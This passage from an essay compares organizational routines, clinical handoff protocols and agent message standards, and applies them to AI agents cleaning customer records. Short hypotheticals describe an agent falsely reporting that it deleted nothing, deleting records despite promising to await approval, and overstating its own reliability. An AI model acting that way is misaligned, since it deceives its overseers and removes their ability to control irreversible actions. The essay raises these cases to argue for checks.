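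Feldman, Pentland and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond Routines as Things*, count objects such as garbage trucks and pricing models among the participants in a routine, so software fits into the theory. But they also stress that the people involved are knowledgeable and often reflect on what they do, which is the source of much of the change in routines. Suppose the database owner removes the family accounts from the agent's list every week. A human assistant would probably stop listing them by the third week without anyone rewriting the procedure, but an agent that starts each time from the same instructions will still list them in week 30.

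An agent that remembers earlier runs could make the same adjustment as the assistant. It might also generalize too far and leave out other pairs that the owner would have liked to see, without anyone noticing that the routine had changed. The vendor could also change the agent's behavior by releasing a new version, even if the team's protocol stays the same. One solution is to let the agent suggest changes to the protocol under the message type "propose" and have a person decide whether to adopt them. The routine can then improve with practice, and the others still know what to expect.

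Feldman and colleagues point out that people often have to vary what they do to keep a routine's overall pattern stable. Variation can also carry meaning. They mention intensive-care doctors who, when handing over a patient, give information out of the usual order to signal that the case needs a longer talk. An agent that orders its reports at random would send such signals by accident.

### Habits from a card game

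In laboratory experiments, researchers can watch a routine form from the beginning. For *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, Cohen and Bacdayan (1994) had pairs play a cooperative card game on computers. *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour* (Egidi, 1995) describes the game's rules and a replication in which 32 pairs each played 40 games.

The game uses six cards, the 2, 3 and 4 of a red suit and of a black suit. Each of the two players holds one card. One card lies face up on a "target", another lies face up beside it, and two lie face down. On each turn, a player either swaps their card for one of these four or passes. One player may swap with the target only if the new card has the same color as the old one, and the other only if it has the same number. The pair finishes when the red 2 is on the target, and earns more for finishing faster.

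In one deal, the color player held the red 2, the number player held the black 4, the target was the black 3, and the black 2 lay face up beside it. Five of Egidi's pairs solved this in four moves:

1. The color player swapped the red 2 for the black 2.
2. The number player picked up the red 2.
3. The color player put the black 2 on the target, which kept the target black.
4. The number player replaced it with the red 2, which kept the number.

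Six other pairs used a different solution with five moves, in which the color player first passed and waited for the partner to put the red 3 on the target. One pair made 20 moves. Egidi argues that each player learned a few personal rules of the form "if I see this, I do that" rather than memorizing whole sequences, since there were too many possible deals. Together, the two players' rules produced a sequence that looked planned, although nobody had planned it.

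Cohen and Bacdayan conclude that people store their parts of a routine in procedural memory, the largely automatic memory for how to do things, which is hard to put into words. This would help explain why routines make work fast and reliable, and also why people sometimes apply them where they do not fit. If someone writes an agent's instructions by asking experienced staff how they work, the instructions will probably have gaps, and watching the staff work would fill some of them. Procedural memory might also be one reason an owner comes to approve the agent's lists without reading them.

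### Private codes and the cost of a merger

Teams also develop their own words. In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure* (2003), Weber and Camerer put students in pairs and gave both members the same 16 pictures of offices. One of them, the "manager", learned which eight pictures to pick and in what order, and had to describe these to the other, the "employee". Both earned more if they finished quickly. One pair at first described a picture at length, mentioning two men in ties, a woman with short blond hair, and graphs on two computers. After several rounds they just said "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same picture "Guy hunching" or "Woman sitting, smiling".

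With these private codes, the average time for a round fell from 249 seconds at the start to 48 seconds in round 20. Weber and Camerer then merged the pairs, so that a manager had to direct both the familiar employee and one from another pair. In the first round after the merger, the average time rose to 130 seconds. The newcomers needed 146 seconds, but the familiar employees also slowed down, to 114. Over the first five rounds the merged groups averaged 111 seconds, compared with 52 in the last five rounds before the merger, and all 11 groups became slower. Over the next five rounds they averaged 61 seconds, still slightly slower than before the merger. Group size does not explain the slowdown, because groups that had three members from the start were as fast as pairs.

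Although participants had seen all the earlier times, they underestimated how long the rounds after the merger would take. On average they predicted 69 seconds, but the rounds took 86. They also tended to blame each other. Employees who came from another pair rated their old manager's skill at 6.7 out of 9 and their new manager's at 4.8. In *Code Creation in Endogenous Merger Experiments*, Feiler and Camerer (2010) let people bid for the extra payment they would want for joining a merged group. Bids were fairly accurate overall, but the people who joined were the lowest bidders, and they had been too optimistic.

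An AI agent that joins an established team is in a similar position to the new employee. When a colleague writes "do the usual with the Hendersons", the agent may not know that this means leaving a family's accounts alone. A glossary, which Weber and Camerer's participants did not have, might shorten the slow period considerably. Their results still suggest that a trial of an agent should run for more than a few rounds and measure how much time the other team members lose. If early results are poor, the team should check for missing vocabulary before it concludes that the agent is incompetent. The team that volunteers for the first trial may also be the one that most underestimates the work.

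### Precise words and vague words

If private codes are efficient but hard to share, an organization has to decide how widely each code should apply. Jacques Crémer, Luis Garicano and Andrea Prat modeled this choice mathematically in 2007. In their model, one person sees what kind of case has come up and describes it to another in a single word. People can learn only a limited number of words, so some words must cover several kinds of case. The more kinds a word covers, the longer the listener needs to work out which one has come up. The best code therefore has precise words for common cases and vague words for rare ones.

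In the customer-records example, suppose two teams receive reports from the agent and see four kinds of suspected duplicates:

| Kind of pair | Consumer team | Business team |
|---|---|---|
| Same customer entered twice | 60% | 10% |
| Family sharing an email address | 20% | 10% |
| Customer who has moved | 10% | 20% |
| One person with home and business accounts | 10% | 60% |

The agent may use only two labels. A label that covers one kind of pair takes the reader no extra time, one that covers two kinds takes 1 minute, and one that covers three takes 2 minutes. The consumer team does best with the labels "entered twice" and "other", which add an average of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 minutes per report. Two labels that each cover two kinds would add 1 minute. The business team's best labels are "two accounts" and "other", which also take it 0.8 minutes.

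If both teams had to use the consumer team's labels, the business team would spend 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 minutes per report, and the average across both teams would be 1.3 minutes, assuming they receive the same number of reports. The best common code has two labels that cover two kinds each, and takes everyone 1 minute per report. It is vaguer than either team's own code and takes 0.2 minutes (12 seconds) longer per report.

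In return, the common code lets the teams understand each other's reports. Suppose a report in the other team's labels takes an extra 5 minutes to read, because the reader has to ask someone what that team means by "other". The common code is then worthwhile if more than 4 percent of reports go to the other team. Crémer, Garicano and Prat find the same trade-off more generally. A common code helps units coordinate but fits each of them less well, so it makes sense where they have a lot to gain from working together.

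The same reasoning applies to named modes. A team whose agent mostly removes exact email matches could have a narrow mode for that job and a broad mode, such as "ask first", for anything unusual. If the whole company uses the same modes, people who change teams will understand them at once, but the modes will probably be less precise than those each team would have chosen.

In the model, a translator can also pass messages between units, so that each unit keeps its own code. An AI agent might do this easily, since it could work from both teams' glossaries. But if it translated the business team's "two accounts" as "entered twice", the consumer team might delete one of the plumber's accounts.

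## What have clinical handoff protocols achieved?

Hospitals have tried for about twenty years to give their staff a shared protocol for handoffs. A handoff is the transfer of an unfinished task, with its information and responsibility, from one party to another. Before going home, for example, a day doctor briefs a night doctor on twenty patients, most of whom the night doctor has never met. Handoffs are a useful test of interaction protocols because some researchers have counted errors and injuries with and without a protocol, as well as asking staff whether they liked it.

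### I-PASS and SBAR, item by item

I-PASS is a protocol that Amy Starmer and her colleagues developed for doctors in training on children's wards. Its name is a mnemonic for five items. In this invented example, a day doctor hands over Maya, a seven-year-old with asthma:

- Illness severity: the sender first says whether the patient is stable, unstable or a "watcher", meaning someone who might get worse. Maya is a watcher.
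- Patient summary: why the patient is in the hospital, what has happened so far and what the plan is. Maya came in yesterday with a severe asthma attack. She no longer needs oxygen and uses an inhaler every three hours.
- Action list: what the receiver has to do. The night doctor should listen to Maya's lungs at 9 p.m. and at midnight.
- Situation awareness and contingency planning: what might go wrong, and what to do then. If Maya needs the inhaler again within two hours, the night doctor should call the senior doctor.
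- Synthesis by receiver: the receiver sums up the case and asks questions. The night doctor says that Maya is a watcher and that he will see her at nine and midnight. If her lungs sound clear, he adds, he will stretch the inhaler to every four hours.

The day doctor now explains that the team tried giving Maya the inhaler every four hours last night and she got worse, so it should stay at every three hours until morning. The doctor had never suggested four hours, and she had left out the failed trial because she did not expect anyone to change the interval.

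SBAR is an older and more general format with four items: situation, background, assessment and recommendation. A nurse phoning the senior doctor at 1 a.m. might say that Maya has needed her inhaler after 90 minutes (situation), that she came in with a severe asthma attack (background), that she seems to be getting worse (assessment) and that the doctor should come now (recommendation). ISBAR adds an introduction. *The use of Introduction, Situation, Background, Assessment, and Recommendation handover* (Lazzari and Rabottini, 2025) describes it as covering the sender's identity and role and the patient's personal details.

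Basic SBAR ends with the sender's request, so it is closer to a message format, whereas I-PASS is a procedure that also gives the receiver a task. *Standardisation Strategies for Nursing Handovers in Paediatric Hospitalisation* (Buck Sainz-Rozas, García Fernández and Duque Domínguez, 2026) lists two versions of SBAR, SBAR-R and ISBARR, that add a step in which the receiver reads the information back.

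### The step in which misunderstanding shows

Senders know what they meant, so they easily overestimate how much they have passed on. Huber, Moyano and Blondon (2024), in *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, recorded 30 doctors in a simulated Friday evening handoff at the University Hospitals of Geneva. Each doctor received four patients, dealt with calls from a nurse and then handed over six patients to a colleague. Only two of the 30 had any previous handoff training.

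Three senior doctors drew up a list of what each handoff should contain. On average, participants passed on 52 percent of the items on the list, and only 37 percent of what they said was on it. Supervisors, who averaged 6.5 more years of experience, did no better than residents. Three other experts might have drawn up a somewhat different list, but the gap between the list and what participants said is large.

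All 30 doctors asked questions when they received their own patients, but only one summarized what the sender had said, and only for one patient. Questions can't replace a summary, because people ask about gaps they have noticed. Maya's night doctor didn't ask about the inhaler because he thought he understood the plan. The misunderstanding came out only when he said what he was going to do. A summary in the receiver's own words is also a better check than word-for-word repetition, which shows only that the receiver heard the message.

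The receiver's synthesis is also hard to keep up. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* (Tufts, Damron and Flesher, 2020) describes a pediatric department in West Virginia where compliance had slipped after I-PASS was introduced. With a new handoff tool in place, receivers gave a synthesis in 25 percent of handoffs. After the residents had further training, they did so in 37 percent, while 93 percent of handoffs included contingency plans.

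Two hospitals in Dublin did much better with a protocol for surgical teams called SIPS. The team names the sickest patients first, presents each patient in ISBAR form and sets priorities for the shift. The receiving team then summarizes the whole meeting. A designated person is responsible for each step. *A Surgical Handover System for Patient Physiology and Safety* (Ryan, Lynn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the receiving team gave a summary in 1 of 25 meetings before SIPS was introduced and in 85 of 98 afterwards. The meetings did not become longer.

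### Nine hospitals and 10,740 admissions

The main evidence that a handoff protocol can protect patients comes from *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014), a study of 10,740 admissions to non-intensive-care children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. The researchers counted errors at each hospital for six months, introduced I-PASS over the next six, and then counted again for six months at the same time of year as the first count.

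| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | Yes |
| Diagnostic errors | 3.3 | 2.1 | Yes |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 | No |
| Preventable adverse events | 4.7 | 3.3 | Yes |
| Non-preventable adverse events | 3.0 | 2.8 | No |

Medical errors fell by 23 percent, and preventable adverse events (injuries caused by errors) fell by 30 percent. Oral handoffs took barely longer, at 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4 before the change, and residents spent about as much of their day with patients and families as before. Medication errors, which made up almost half of all errors at the start, hardly changed, probably because many of them are unrelated to handoffs.

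The study compared each hospital with its own past and had no control hospitals that carried on as usual during the same months. Errors might therefore have fallen for some other reason, such as a separate safety campaign. The hospitals started in three waves between 2011 and 2013, so a single outside event is unlikely to explain the drop, but separate events at each hospital could.

The nurses who searched for errors knew whether I-PASS was in use, which may have influenced what they recorded. Two doctors who did not know this then classified each incident. They agreed in only about 70 percent of cases and settled the rest by discussion. The rate of non-preventable injuries stayed stable, which is reassuring because it would probably have fallen too if the nurses had become less thorough.

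Error rates fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. At one of the others, they fell from 20.8 to 16.6 per 100 admissions, and at two they rose, from 22.1 to 26.0 and from 19.0 to 20.2. If every hospital had kept its earlier error rate, the nine would have recorded about 1,260 errors in the second period instead of 981. Roughly two-thirds of this difference came from two hospitals that had started with 54 and 56 errors per 100 admissions, more than twice the rate of any other hospital. A team whose handoffs already work well should therefore expect a smaller gain than the average.

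### What randomized trials found

A randomized trial assigns the protocol by chance, so other changes at a hospital should affect both groups alike. In *Structured patient handoff on an internal medicine ward*, Tam, Nijjar and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 18 ward teams in Vancouver to continue as usual or use a standardized handoff. The teams using the standardized handoff had a 45-minute training session, rules for which patients to hand over, a mnemonic similar to I-PASS, and a fixed time and quiet place to meet.

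These teams handed over more patients, 63 per 1,000 patient-nights compared with 47. But reviewers found errors in the care of 12 of their 250 patients (4.8 percent) and 8 of the other group's 196 (4.1 percent), and death rates were also similar. With so few errors, the true effect could range from halving the risk to almost tripling it. The trial therefore neither supports nor contradicts the nine-hospital study. Tam and colleagues also cite a randomized trial in a surgical training program that found no difference in deaths, errors or length of stay.

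A trial in Argentina is harder to reconcile with the earlier success. Between July 2018 and May 2019, six pediatric intensive care units there introduced a Spanish version of I-PASS. The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which every unit switches from its old practice to the new one on a randomly chosen date. After the switch, staff included significantly more of the required items in their handoffs, but the rate of preventable adverse events stayed at 60.4 per 1,000 days of hospital care. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 26 percent reduction to a 34 percent increase, so a 30 percent reduction, as in the nine hospitals, lies just outside it.

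Supporters of I-PASS reply that intensive care units are already very careful, so a better handoff can prevent little additional harm. They also say that staff who know about a trial may improve their handoffs before they officially adopt I-PASS, which would hide part of its effect. The two studies also measured harm differently, since the Argentine researchers relied on medical records, whereas Starmer and colleagues also collected reports from nurses and residents. These explanations are reasonable, but nobody has tested them, and they could account for almost any negative result.

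Other studies in intensive care found similar results. PSNet's *Effect of Standardized Handoff Curriculum on Improved Clinician Preparedness* summarizes a 2018 stepped-wedge trial by Parent, LaGrone and colleagues in eight units. With the standardized curriculum, clinicians said a poor handoff had left them unprepared for their shift after 7 percent of handoffs, compared with 10 percent without it, but patients did not leave intensive care sooner or spend less time on ventilators. *OR-to-ICU Handoff-Specific Contributors to Diagnostic Errors and Uncertainty*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes a study in which a standard procedure for handoffs from the operating room to intensive care reduced omissions but did not change death rates or length of stay.

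### More studies, similar weaknesses

Reviews of the whole field are more positive than these trials, largely because they include many weaker studies. *Daily handover in surgery* (Ryan, McHugh and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 41 studies of ways to improve shift handoffs between surgeons. It concluded that many of these methods appear to work, and seven of the twelve kinds of patient outcome improved significantly. But 38 of the studies compared results before and after the change, and only two were randomized.

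Lazzari and Rabottini combined 29 studies of SBAR and ISBAR in a meta-analysis and concluded that ISBAR reduces medical errors and improves patient safety. None of the studies was a randomized trial, and almost all were cross-sectional, meaning they compared people or wards at a single point in time. Wards that use ISBAR may also have more staff or better managers, which could explain their better results, and combining the studies does not rule this out. The review also did not exclude studies for poor quality.

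More recent studies have similar limits. *Implementation of a PEWS-integrated electronic SBAR handover model for pediatric inpatients*, a single-hospital study, reports fewer handoff errors and adverse events with an electronic form of SBAR, but it compared two separate time periods and was not randomized. The Dublin study, also a before-and-after comparison, followed 2,261 patients. The share whose vital signs had improved 24 hours after the handoff rose from 20.0 to 26.8 percent, and the share of days on which junior doctors reported safety problems fell from 20 to 5 percent. Deaths, transfers to intensive care and length of stay did not change.

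There is strong evidence that handoff protocols lead people to pass on more of the required information. It is reasonable to think that I-PASS reduced errors on at least some ordinary children's wards. There is no good evidence that handoff protocols reduce deaths or shorten hospital stays, although most of these studies were too small to detect a modest effect on deaths.

### Was it the mnemonic or the training?

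The mnemonic was only one part of the program that the nine hospitals introduced. Residents attended a two-hour workshop on teamwork and I-PASS, practiced for an hour in role plays and could work through a computer module. Senior doctors learned to teach the method, observed handoffs and gave feedback. The hospitals also ran a campaign with a logo and posters to remind staff of the program. Starmer and colleagues call this package a "bundle" and acknowledge that their study cannot show which parts were essential.

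The 2024 review by Ryan and colleagues does not settle this either, because only seven of its 41 studies used a mnemonic and none used one alone. Results from hospitals that introduced smaller packages give some idea of what the rest of the bundle contributes.

*I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* (Kapuria, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) describes an Atlanta hospital that could not provide the full I-PASS bundle. The hospital instead gave its doctors the mnemonic, a template in the electronic records, and a chat message to replace the handoff conversation. In a survey, 79 percent of respondents were satisfied with shift handoffs, but staff used the template only 45 percent of the time and stopped using it when the project ended.

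In interviews, 13 of the staff explained why. They had to fill in the template for every patient, including stable ones, and suspected that the night staff did not read it. One had tried "half-heartedly" for a couple of months and then given up. Many preferred the chat, partly because they could see that the other person had received the message. Several said that people would use a handoff process consistently only if it was mandatory and someone checked.

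Two orthopedic departments in Boston had more success with a template. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, announced the template by email, sent reminders, wrote politely to people who did not use it and changed it when staff made suggestions. The department's chairman backed the project. After 18 months, eight of nine items appeared significantly more often in written handoffs.

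However, readmissions, infections, blood clots and delirium did not differ significantly between the 1,012 patients before the change and the 972 after it. In a survey, 60 percent of staff believed the template had reduced errors and near misses. They may have been right, since the researchers did not count errors directly, but their impression is weak evidence without a significant change in the measured outcomes.

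Training and follow-up therefore seem to strongly affect whether people use a mnemonic at all, but they do not guarantee safer care. The Argentine units had a workshop, simulations, a publicity campaign and observation with feedback, much like the nine hospitals, and still saw no fall in adverse events. Handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. To separate the effects of the mnemonic and the teamwork training, researchers would have to assign some wards the mnemonic alone, some the training alone and some both, and then count errors in each group.

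### How far should each ward adapt the protocol?

The complaints in Atlanta are a good reason to adapt handoffs locally. A full handoff for every patient may suit a small children's ward, but it takes too long for a night doctor who covers a hundred patients. Specialties also need different information. The orthopedic departments added plans for antibiotics and blood thinners because staff said colleagues often communicated these poorly. Buck Sainz-Rozas and colleagues, who reviewed nursing handoffs on children's wards, also favor handoffs that suit a particular unit or can adapt to it. Only four of the 19 studies they could use had examined children's wards directly.

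A standard loses its purpose if wards can adapt it without limits. Suppose one ward drops contingency plans for stable patients and another keeps them. A night doctor who covers both and finds no plan cannot tell whether the sender expects no trouble or the ward doesn't write plans for stable patients. One of the doctors in Atlanta said that colleagues hand over in different ways and look for different information, so it is hard to expect much from any handoff until the process is standard.

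Staff are also likely to drop the items that take the most effort, which may be the most useful ones. In West Virginia, staff stated illness severity in only 13 percent of handoffs, even after retraining. In Boston, staff included contingency plans less often over time, and the researchers did not measure whether receivers summarized the handoff back.

A sensible compromise is to fix the order and the essential items and let each unit add to them or define them more precisely. Heilman, Flanigan and colleagues (2016) did roughly this in *Adapting the I-PASS Handoff Program for Emergency Department Inter-Shift Handoffs*. Staff in their focus groups largely accepted the order and content of I-PASS but wanted the patient summary to include where the patient would probably go next. A survey also led to several changes in wording.

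Hospitals can also check whether staff follow the adapted version. *Handoffs and transitions in critical care*, the plan for a trial in 12 American intensive care units, combines customized procedures with a measure of adherence. Hospitals can then distinguish a deliberate change to the protocol from a gradual failure to use it.

### What carries over to AI agents

Even if the best clinical result applied fully to AI agents, it would only moderately reduce the risk of delegating to them. The agent in the earlier calculation has an 85 percent chance of removing the duplicate customer records correctly. If better handoffs prevented 23 percent of its failures, that chance would rise to about 88 percent, still below the 90 percent the team requires when there is no approval step. The actual effect could be larger or smaller, since misunderstandings may cause a different share of an agent's failures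 than of a hospital's.

Hospitals struggle to make handoffs complete, but software can do this easily by blocking a handoff until the agent has filled in every item. However, more complete handoffs did not measurably improve patients' outcomes in Boston or Argentina. Stenquist and colleagues also note that their method could not measure whether handoffs were accurate. A team evaluating an agent's handoffs should therefore check a sample against the database instead of counting filled fields.

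The receiver's synthesis is probably the most useful part to copy, and either the agent or the human can be the receiver. When the agent receives the task, the database owner can ask what it will do with the married couple who share an email address and the plumber with two accounts. It is harder for the agent to answer these questions by just rewording the instruction. Its later actions may still differ from its answers.

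When a person takes over from the agent, that person should give the summary. Suppose the agent stops after it has deleted one record from each of 290 pairs, left 40 pairs alone and set 82 aside for a decision. A colleague skims the report and says in her summary that the table is ready for the migration. Someone has to check the summary to notice that she missed the 82 pairs. In a hospital, the day doctor does this. Here, the agent or a second colleague who has read the log could do it.

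Clinical protocols also depend on training that the sender and receiver share. Stenquist and colleagues note that "watcher" has no formal definition, and doctors rely on experience to decide which patients are watchers. Tam and colleagues suggest that experienced night doctors may have coped well even without a handoff, because they could read the chart and respond quickly when a nurse called. An agent may not fill such gaps as doctors do, and a person who takes over from it may know little about databases. A protocol for agents therefore has to define its labels more exactly. For instance, "doubtful" could mean any pair of records with matching emails and different surnames.

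A night doctor with a question can usually phone the day doctor, who remembers the patient. An agent may keep no memory of its work beyond the log. If the log records that the agent left 40 pairs alone but not why, the agent may give a plausible guess when someone later asks for the reason. The handoff should therefore include the reasons for unusual decisions as well as the results.

Finally, a clinical handoff transfers responsibility. Once the night doctor has taken over, he is responsible for Maya's care, and both doctors know it. If one agent passes the customer records to another overnight, a person is still responsible for the records. The handoff should name that person, and the second agent must ask them before deleting anything it is unsure about.

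## What happened when messages between agents were standardized?

A night doctor who hears that a patient is a "watcher" can rely on training shared with the day doctor, but programs from different companies have no shared training, so their designers have to spell out what each message means. In the early 1990s, computer scientists tried to do this by defining a small set of message types that every software agent would use in the same way. A few years earlier, a software company had tried something similar with office workers. Both attempts fell short of their designers' hopes, for reasons that help in judging the standards AI companies have introduced since 2024.

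### From speech acts to message types

The idea of a message type comes from philosophy. J. L. Austin pointed out that people often use words to do something rather than to describe it. A registrar who says "I pronounce you married" changes two people's legal status, and the sentence is neither true nor false in the ordinary sense. Winograd (1987), in *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work*, lists the five kinds of speech act that the philosopher John Searle later distinguished. In the customer-records example, they could be:

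- Assertive: the speaker vouches that something is true ("The table contains 412 suspected pairs").
- Directive: the speaker tries to get the listener to do something ("Delete the newer record"). Questions belong here too.
- Commissive: the speaker takes on a future action ("I'll send the list by noon").
- Declaration: the speaker changes a situation by saying so ("You are now the owner of this table").
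- Expressive: the speaker expresses an attitude ("Sorry about the plumber's account").

The kind of act a message performs is separate from its content. In an example from *Agent Communication* (Chopra and Singh, 2012), an agent can inform someone that a door is open, request that it be open or promise that it will be. In ordinary speech, the wording often leaves the kind of act unclear. "There are a lot of duplicates in this table" may be a remark or an order, depending on who says it to whom.

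KQML, a language that came out of a research program of the US defense agency DARPA, put the kind of act in a separate field. One program could "tell" another a fact, ask it a question or subscribe to its updates. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), which started in Switzerland in 1996, then developed a more precisely defined language with 22 message types. Its members included Hewlett-Packard, IBM and British Telecom. In simplified form, a FIPA message from the records agent might be:

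```
(propose
  :sender    records-agent
  :receiver  database-owner
  :content   "delete the 412 records on the attached list"
  :reply-by  Thursday noon)
```

A program that receives this message can tell that it needs an answer by Thursday noon, even if it cannot interpret the content.

### The contract net, message by message

Message types are more useful when a procedure determines which type may follow which. The best-known such procedure is the contract net protocol, which Reid Smith published in 1980 and FIPA later adapted to its own message types. It divides work among programs much as a company invites bids for a job. Suppose the team has a coordinating program, the "manager", and three agents that could look for duplicates.

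1. Call for proposals. The manager describes the task to all three agents. It states who may bid (agents with read access to the table), what a bid must contain (the time needed and the expected chance of a correct result) and the deadline (10 a.m.).
2. Bid. The first agent proposes to compare email addresses in five minutes and gives itself an 80 percent chance of being right. The second proposes to compare names, addresses and order histories in two hours, and puts its chance at 92 percent. The third sends a refusal because it is busy.
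3. Award. The manager accepts the second bid and rejects the first.
4. Report. The second agent sends its list of 412 pairs. If it could not finish, it would send a failure message with the reason.

The manager doesn't have to know in advance which agents are free, and each agent decides whether to bid. Anyone who reads the log can also check the order of the messages and spot errors, such as an agent sending a report for a job it never won. The protocol makes the conversation predictable, but it does not show which records the agent will put on its list.

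The main weakness is that the manager relies on what the bidders report about themselves. Smith designed the protocol for machines that cooperate on a single problem and have no reason to exaggerate, but even an honest agent can be overconfident. If both bidders are actually right 85 percent of the time, the manager has only picked the more confident one. Because 92 percent is above the 90 percent the team requires for skipping approval, the manager might also conclude that nobody needs to check the list. More bidders would make this worse, because the highest of many estimates is more likely to be too high. A manager that compared the agents' past results instead would avoid much of the problem.

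### Definitions that nobody can check

Agents from different companies can work together only if they mean the same thing by "inform" or "agree". FIPA defined these types by the sender's beliefs and intentions, an approach it took from Arcol, a language that France Télécom had developed for its own systems. Under FIPA's definition, agent *i* may inform agent *j* of a statement φ only if

*B*ᵢφ ∧ ¬*B*ᵢ(*Bif*ⱼφ ∨ *Uif*ⱼφ).

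The first part means *i* believes φ. The second means *i* does not believe *j* already has an opinion on φ, either firm (*Bif*) or tentative (*Uif*). The message is meant to get *j* to believe φ too.

Nobody outside the agent can check either condition. Munindar Singh (1999) objects that there is no uniform way to determine the beliefs and intentions of independently built agents. Suppose the records agent informs the owner that it has deleted nothing, but 40 records are missing. The agent followed the standard if it mistakenly believed what it wrote, and broke it otherwise. The owner cannot tell which happened, and often the agent's vendor can't either. Most programs don't store their "beliefs" in a list, and two programs with identical lists can still behave differently because the rest of their code differs. If the agent is built on a language model, nobody can yet interpret the model's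 billions of numerical weights reliably enough to determine whether the agent believed its message.

FIPA's definition of "inform" also rules out some useful messages. When the night doctor repeats the plan for Maya, he tells the day doctor something she already believes. Strictly speaking, he could not "inform" her of it unless he rephrased it as a statement about his own understanding. The definition also requires sincerity, which is hard to assume when agents negotiate for companies with opposing interests.

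Singh proposes to define messages by the public commitments they create. In a notation that is now common, C(*x*, *y*, *p*, *q*) means that *x* is committed to *y* to bring about *q* if *p* becomes true. When the agent proposes to delete the 412 records, it commits itself to the owner to delete exactly those records if she accepts. The two approaches differ most clearly over promises:

| Message from the agent | Meaning by mental state | Meaning by commitment |
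|---|---|---|
| Inform: "I have deleted nothing" | The agent believes this and wants the owner to believe it | The agent is answerable for the statement, which the owner can compare with the database log |
| Agree: "I will send the list by noon" | The agent intends to send the list | The agent owes the list by noon, unless the owner releases it or the rules let it cancel |

In FIPA's definition, an agent that sends "agree" only informs the other party that it intends to act. If it intends at 9 a.m. to send the list, says so, and drops the plan at 10, it has said nothing false, even though the owner has arranged her afternoon around the list. If "agree" creates a commitment, the agent is still obliged to send the list, and she can check whether it has complied from the messages and the time alone.

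This helps predictability because a team can plan around what an agent has committed to do without knowing how the agent works. "Agree" would still mean the same thing even if the vendor replaced the underlying model. The commitment can also include rules for cancellation. For instance, the agent might be allowed to withdraw a proposal only until the owner has answered.

A commitment does not prevent a breach, though. If the agent promises to wait for approval and deletes the records anyway, the team can prove the breach from the log, but the records will still be gone. Commitments also have to refer to something people can observe. A commitment to "delete the 412 records on the list" is easy to check, but a commitment to "delete all duplicates" is as unclear as the original instruction.

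### Why companies did not adopt FIPA's language

Several software platforms for building agents adopted FIPA's language, including JADE, which researchers used widely. But FIPA never got the commercial support it hoped for. FIPA's Swiss organization dissolved in 2005, and a standards committee of the engineering association IEEE took over its work.

No study has established which cause was decisive. The uncheckable definitions probably contributed, since a company could not test whether a supplier's agents complied. A more practical difficulty, according to Chopra and Singh, is that applications differ so much that a broad standard meaning is rarely adequate, so developers add their own meanings without documenting them. KQML had already split into dialects, and its users were notorious for expressing almost everything as some form of "tell". Two agents could therefore exchange valid messages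 and still misunderstand each other. Chopra and Singh recommend replacing the fixed set of message types with ones defined for each application in terms of commitments. This would restore precision, but an agent would have to learn a new vocabulary for every application, a drawback that Crémer, Garicano and Prat's model predicts for local codes.

FIPA may also have come too early. Around 2000, a retailer's computers could fetch a supplier's prices through an ordinary web service with a fixed format. Few companies had agents that could negotiate or choose their own actions, so few needed a language for agents to communicate in. This explanation is more encouraging for today's standards than the first, because companies now have many such agents.

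### Office workers who had to label their messages

The Coordinator, an office communication program from the 1980s, tested message types with people. Fernando Flores and Terry Winograd based it on speech-act theory, and Flores's company, Action Technologies, sold it for personal computers. *Computer Systems and the Design of Organizational Interaction* (Flores, Graves and colleagues, 1988) describes how it worked. A user who wanted something from a colleague chose "Request" from a menu, typed the request in ordinary language and could add dates for the reply, completion and a reminder. The program did not try to interpret the text, so a request could be just "Noon?" if both people knew that it meant lunch.

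The colleague's menu then offered replies such as "Promise", "Counter-offer", "Decline" and "Report-completion". After a promise, "Cancel" replaced "Decline" on the menu. When the colleague reported that the work was done, the requester could declare the request satisfied or send it back. In return for labeling their messages, users could call up a list of everything they had promised and everything others still owed them.

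The designers acknowledged several drawbacks. The labels could sound unfriendly to new users, and some found the system regimented. It was hard to merely suggest an action and see how a colleague reacted, because every message either was a request or was not. There was a "Free-form" option, but choosing it showed that the sender had decided not to make a request. Programmers adapting the software for Italy were told to avoid the Italian word for "request", because only the government requests things and other people "invite".

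Suchman (1993), in *Do Categories Have Politics?*, argues that categories like the Coordinator's impose discipline on the people who have to use them. Office workers already have elaborate ways of classifying what others say and do. The Coordinator replaced these with a few categories that suited computers and managers, and it produced a record that people could later use to hold each other to account. Suchman also notes, based on studies of real conversations, that a speaker's intention often takes shape as the listener responds, so the speaker may not know the right label in advance. She finds it contradictory that the designers promised to bring order to confused workplaces but reported the best results where people's authority was already clear.

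Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, replies with an analogy to bookkeeping. His grandfather ran a small business by putting customers' money in his pocket and paying suppliers out of it. As the business grew, he needed proper records, and a company with thousands of employees could not function if everyone kept accounts in their own way. In Winograd's view, explicit requests and promises likewise help people coordinate when they are too far apart to rely on personal contact. He grants Suchman that explicit labels suit some settings better than others, that the people who do the work must help design the categories, and that it is dangerous to think any set of categories captures everything that matters. Suchman (1995), in *Speech Acts and Voices*, answers that people who design such systems are also designing organizational life.

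The field reports fit Winograd's concessions better than either side's general position. He reports much more success with engineering change orders in a large manufacturing division than with researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. Suchman cites studies in which users adopted some features and ignored others. *In search of coherence* (Ducheneaut and Watts, 2005) reviews further studies. In one, a user tried to avoid making requests, especially to directors. In another, the program made people's exchanges less rich and sometimes forced them to break established norms. These reports describe particular workplaces, and the favorable ones come largely from the designers, so they do not show how much labeling helps or harms on average. They suggest that labeling works better for orderly, repetitive work than for work with unsettled goals, which is a problem for a protocol meant to help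 with unclear tasks.

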